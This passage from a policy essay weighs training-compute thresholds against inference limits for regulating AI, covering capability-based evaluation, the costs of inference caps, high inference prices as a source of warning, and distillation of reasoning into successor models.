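A regulator could account for inference by setting the training limit lower, but the margin would have to be large. Suppose a feared capability normally appears in models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and users can run a thousand times the normal inference. At an exchange rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference to one of training, that inference is worth 2.1 orders of magnitude of training, so the limit would have to be about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Developers could then build little beyond the size of eight models listed in the European Commission's guidelines, which have 0.6 to 3.8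 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A policy that also limited inference could permit much larger models because the training limit would need a smaller margin.

Defenders of training limits can also point out that the most impressive results from scaffolds and large inference budgets mostly used leading models. Goemans and colleagues consider this objection to their argument and reply that even if the best model sets the upper limit on capability, cheaper and more widely available models also become more capable, so more people can reach a given level of danger. That seems right, because a terrorist group doesn't need the best model if last year's is good enough with ten times the inference.

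### Measuring capability instead of limiting compute

Instead of limiting compute, a regulator could regulate models by what they can do at realistic budgets. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. A developer might consider an amateur with $1,000, a criminal group with $100,000 and a state with $10 million, and choose different safeguards for each. Regulating by capability would cover a small model that becomes dangerous with heavy inference, without restricting a large model that stays harmless. Ord notes that EU law already allows this approach, because the AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. In California, the legislature would have to change SB 53.

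Finding out what a model can do with $10 million of inference may cost millions, and forecasts from smaller budgets are unreliable. By contrast, a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Nobody could run the expensive tests on every model, so regulators would still need a cheap way to decide which ones to examine. Training compute can serve as that first filter, as Ansari suggests, provided that regulators can also select models below the threshold.

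Measuring a model's capability also doesn't limit it. A test estimates B\*, but if a model reaches the danger level at $100,000 per task, the developer still has to withhold it, add safeguards or keep users below that amount. Piochi's test at the largest deployment budget likewise gives a bound only if the provider enforces that budget. So when tests show that a model is dangerous within an affordable budget, a regulator can use the results to decide where to set an inference limit, but they don't replace the limit.

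### What an inference limit would cost

Ord says that extra inference helps most on tasks with a checkable answer and on tasks that take people a long time. These include much of mathematics, programming and scientific research, so a strict cap on inference would remove some of the most valuable uses of AI, such as AlphaProof's longest runs.

Security work would suffer too, because defenders use the same methods as attackers. Goemans and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with tools such as a debugger and found a previously unknown flaw in real software in 2024. The search for such a flaw looks much the same on a provider's computers whether the user plans to report it or exploit it. If attackers can run a downloadable model on their own machines, a cap at commercial providers restricts defenders more than attackers.

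Providers could offer larger budgets to verified researchers and security teams. They would then need to check people's identities and decide whose work deserves an exception. Goemans and colleagues report that proposals for identity checks by cloud providers have already drawn privacy objections. Ansari adds that monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training runs does, since each query can reveal what a person is working on.

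The effect on inequality depends on whom the cap applies to. Wealthier users can already buy more inference. Ord recalls Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a person on the street drink the same Coke, and says that era is over for AI, because OpenAI now charges ten times as much for a higher tier. A cap on all customers would narrow this gap but widen the one between customers and anyone exempt, most obviously the developer. Ord's greatest concern about unequal access is that a company or government might privately use a million times the usual inference on an important task of its own.

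An inference limit may also fail against the most powerful actors. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference, including rate limits and identity checks, and found that companies already sell the technology behind 15 of them. But none was adequate against a technically capable state that runs the models itself. The regulator could reduce the burden on everyone else by limiting only models for which B\* appears affordable.

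### High cost as a source of warning

Ord also gives a reason to welcome dependence on inference. When a new ability comes from training, the company can use the chips it trained on to run many copies of the model as soon as training ends. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated the number in the millions. If the ability instead needs a hundred times more inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, so the immediate effect on the world is smaller.

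The price would also be higher. If inference replaced two large steps in training, a system that could have cost $1 an hour might cost $10,000 an hour. Few employers would use it at first, but researchers could study it, and politicians could see what was coming. Ord imagines a six-hour demonstration of superhuman AI at the United Nations for $1 million an hour. As the price fell, new groups of users would gain access gradually. Stolen or downloadable models would also be less useful, since anyone running them would still have to pay for the inference.

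How much warning this gives depends on how quickly costs fall. The table shows how long a price would take to fall from $10,000 an hour to $10 an hour.

| Yearly fall in cost | Time to reach $10 an hour |
|---|---|
| 10-fold, a rough figure from the 80,000 Hours interview | 3 years |
| 13-fold, Roodman and Bye | 2.7 years |
| 73-fold, Ruiloba Portilla | 1.6 years |

Ord cautions that prices can't keep falling like this for ever and might level off while a system is still too expensive for most work. But a government can't count on that when it estimates how long it has to prepare.

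High prices protect much better against mass use than against a single harmful act, because someone running millions of copies has to pay for all of them, while someone designing one weapon pays only once. Ord points out that inference may make this kind of single-act misuse easier, since more models can reach the necessary performance on a few tasks. New abilities also aren't always expensive. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a set of expert-level physics calculations for about $2 each. Companies may also keep their most expensive runs private, in which case the public gets no warning.

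### When inference produces training data

Inference can also improve the next model. A company can have a model reason at great length, keep the best results and train another model on them. In mathematics and programming, the company can check the results automatically. In other fields, it might generate many essays, edit them heavily and keep those that score best for accuracy and insight.

Repeating this process gives what researchers call iterated distillation and amplification:

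1. Use a lot of inference to make the current model perform better than it normally does.
2. Train a new model to produce the same results with little inference.
3. Start again with the new model.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Its network learned to choose, without searching, the moves it had previously found by searching. The program played 25,000 games before each update, and Ord calculates that it went through about 1,160 rounds. It started from random play and within 36 hours was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

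The process might stall much sooner for language models than for Go, which has exact rules and a clear winner. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord gave this exact method perhaps a 10% chance of working for language models, though he thought something similar had a substantial chance. Ruiloba Portilla considers this process a more serious challenge to training thresholds than heavy inference by users. Smaller models and cheaper inference reduce the cost of producing training data that requires long reasoning. Public data can't show whether companies already have the process working.

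Training can undermine an inference limit by reducing the inference compute that an ability requires. Suppose a model reaches the danger level only with a thousand times its normal budget, and the operator caps it at a hundred times. If somebody trains a successor on the results of a few uncapped runs, it might reach the same level at the normal budget, which would put B\* below the unchanged cap. Even capped runs could help train such a successor, because millions of them can each contribute one good example.

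A training limit can interrupt this process, but a limit in FLOP may be too coarse. In the s1 experiment, a model learned to reason at length in about seven processor-hours of training. With the chip speed and utilisation that the Commission assumes for an H100, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly an eight-thousandth of MIRI's proposed limit on further training. The training examples came from a stronger model, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could improve itself with so little compute.

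Regulators may also find it hard to tell which computation is training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that monitors can currently distinguish training from inference by their patterns of computation, but that this may become harder as the two converge. When a model generates data, the chips are running inference, but someone may later use that data for training.

The law only partly covers the use of inference for training. Ord notes that inference used in training counts towards the EU threshold, but says the duties apply only when a company places the model on the EU market. Ansari cites legal research that reads the Act as covering internal use with narrow exceptions, although nobody has worked out what this means for inference in practice. California's law addresses internal use more directly, normally requiring large developers to send the state a quarterly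 summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They don't have to report how much inference they use or whether the output goes into training. The operator of a contained system could control the use of inference for training more simply by forbidding changes to the system's parameters and keeping its outputs out of any successor's training data.
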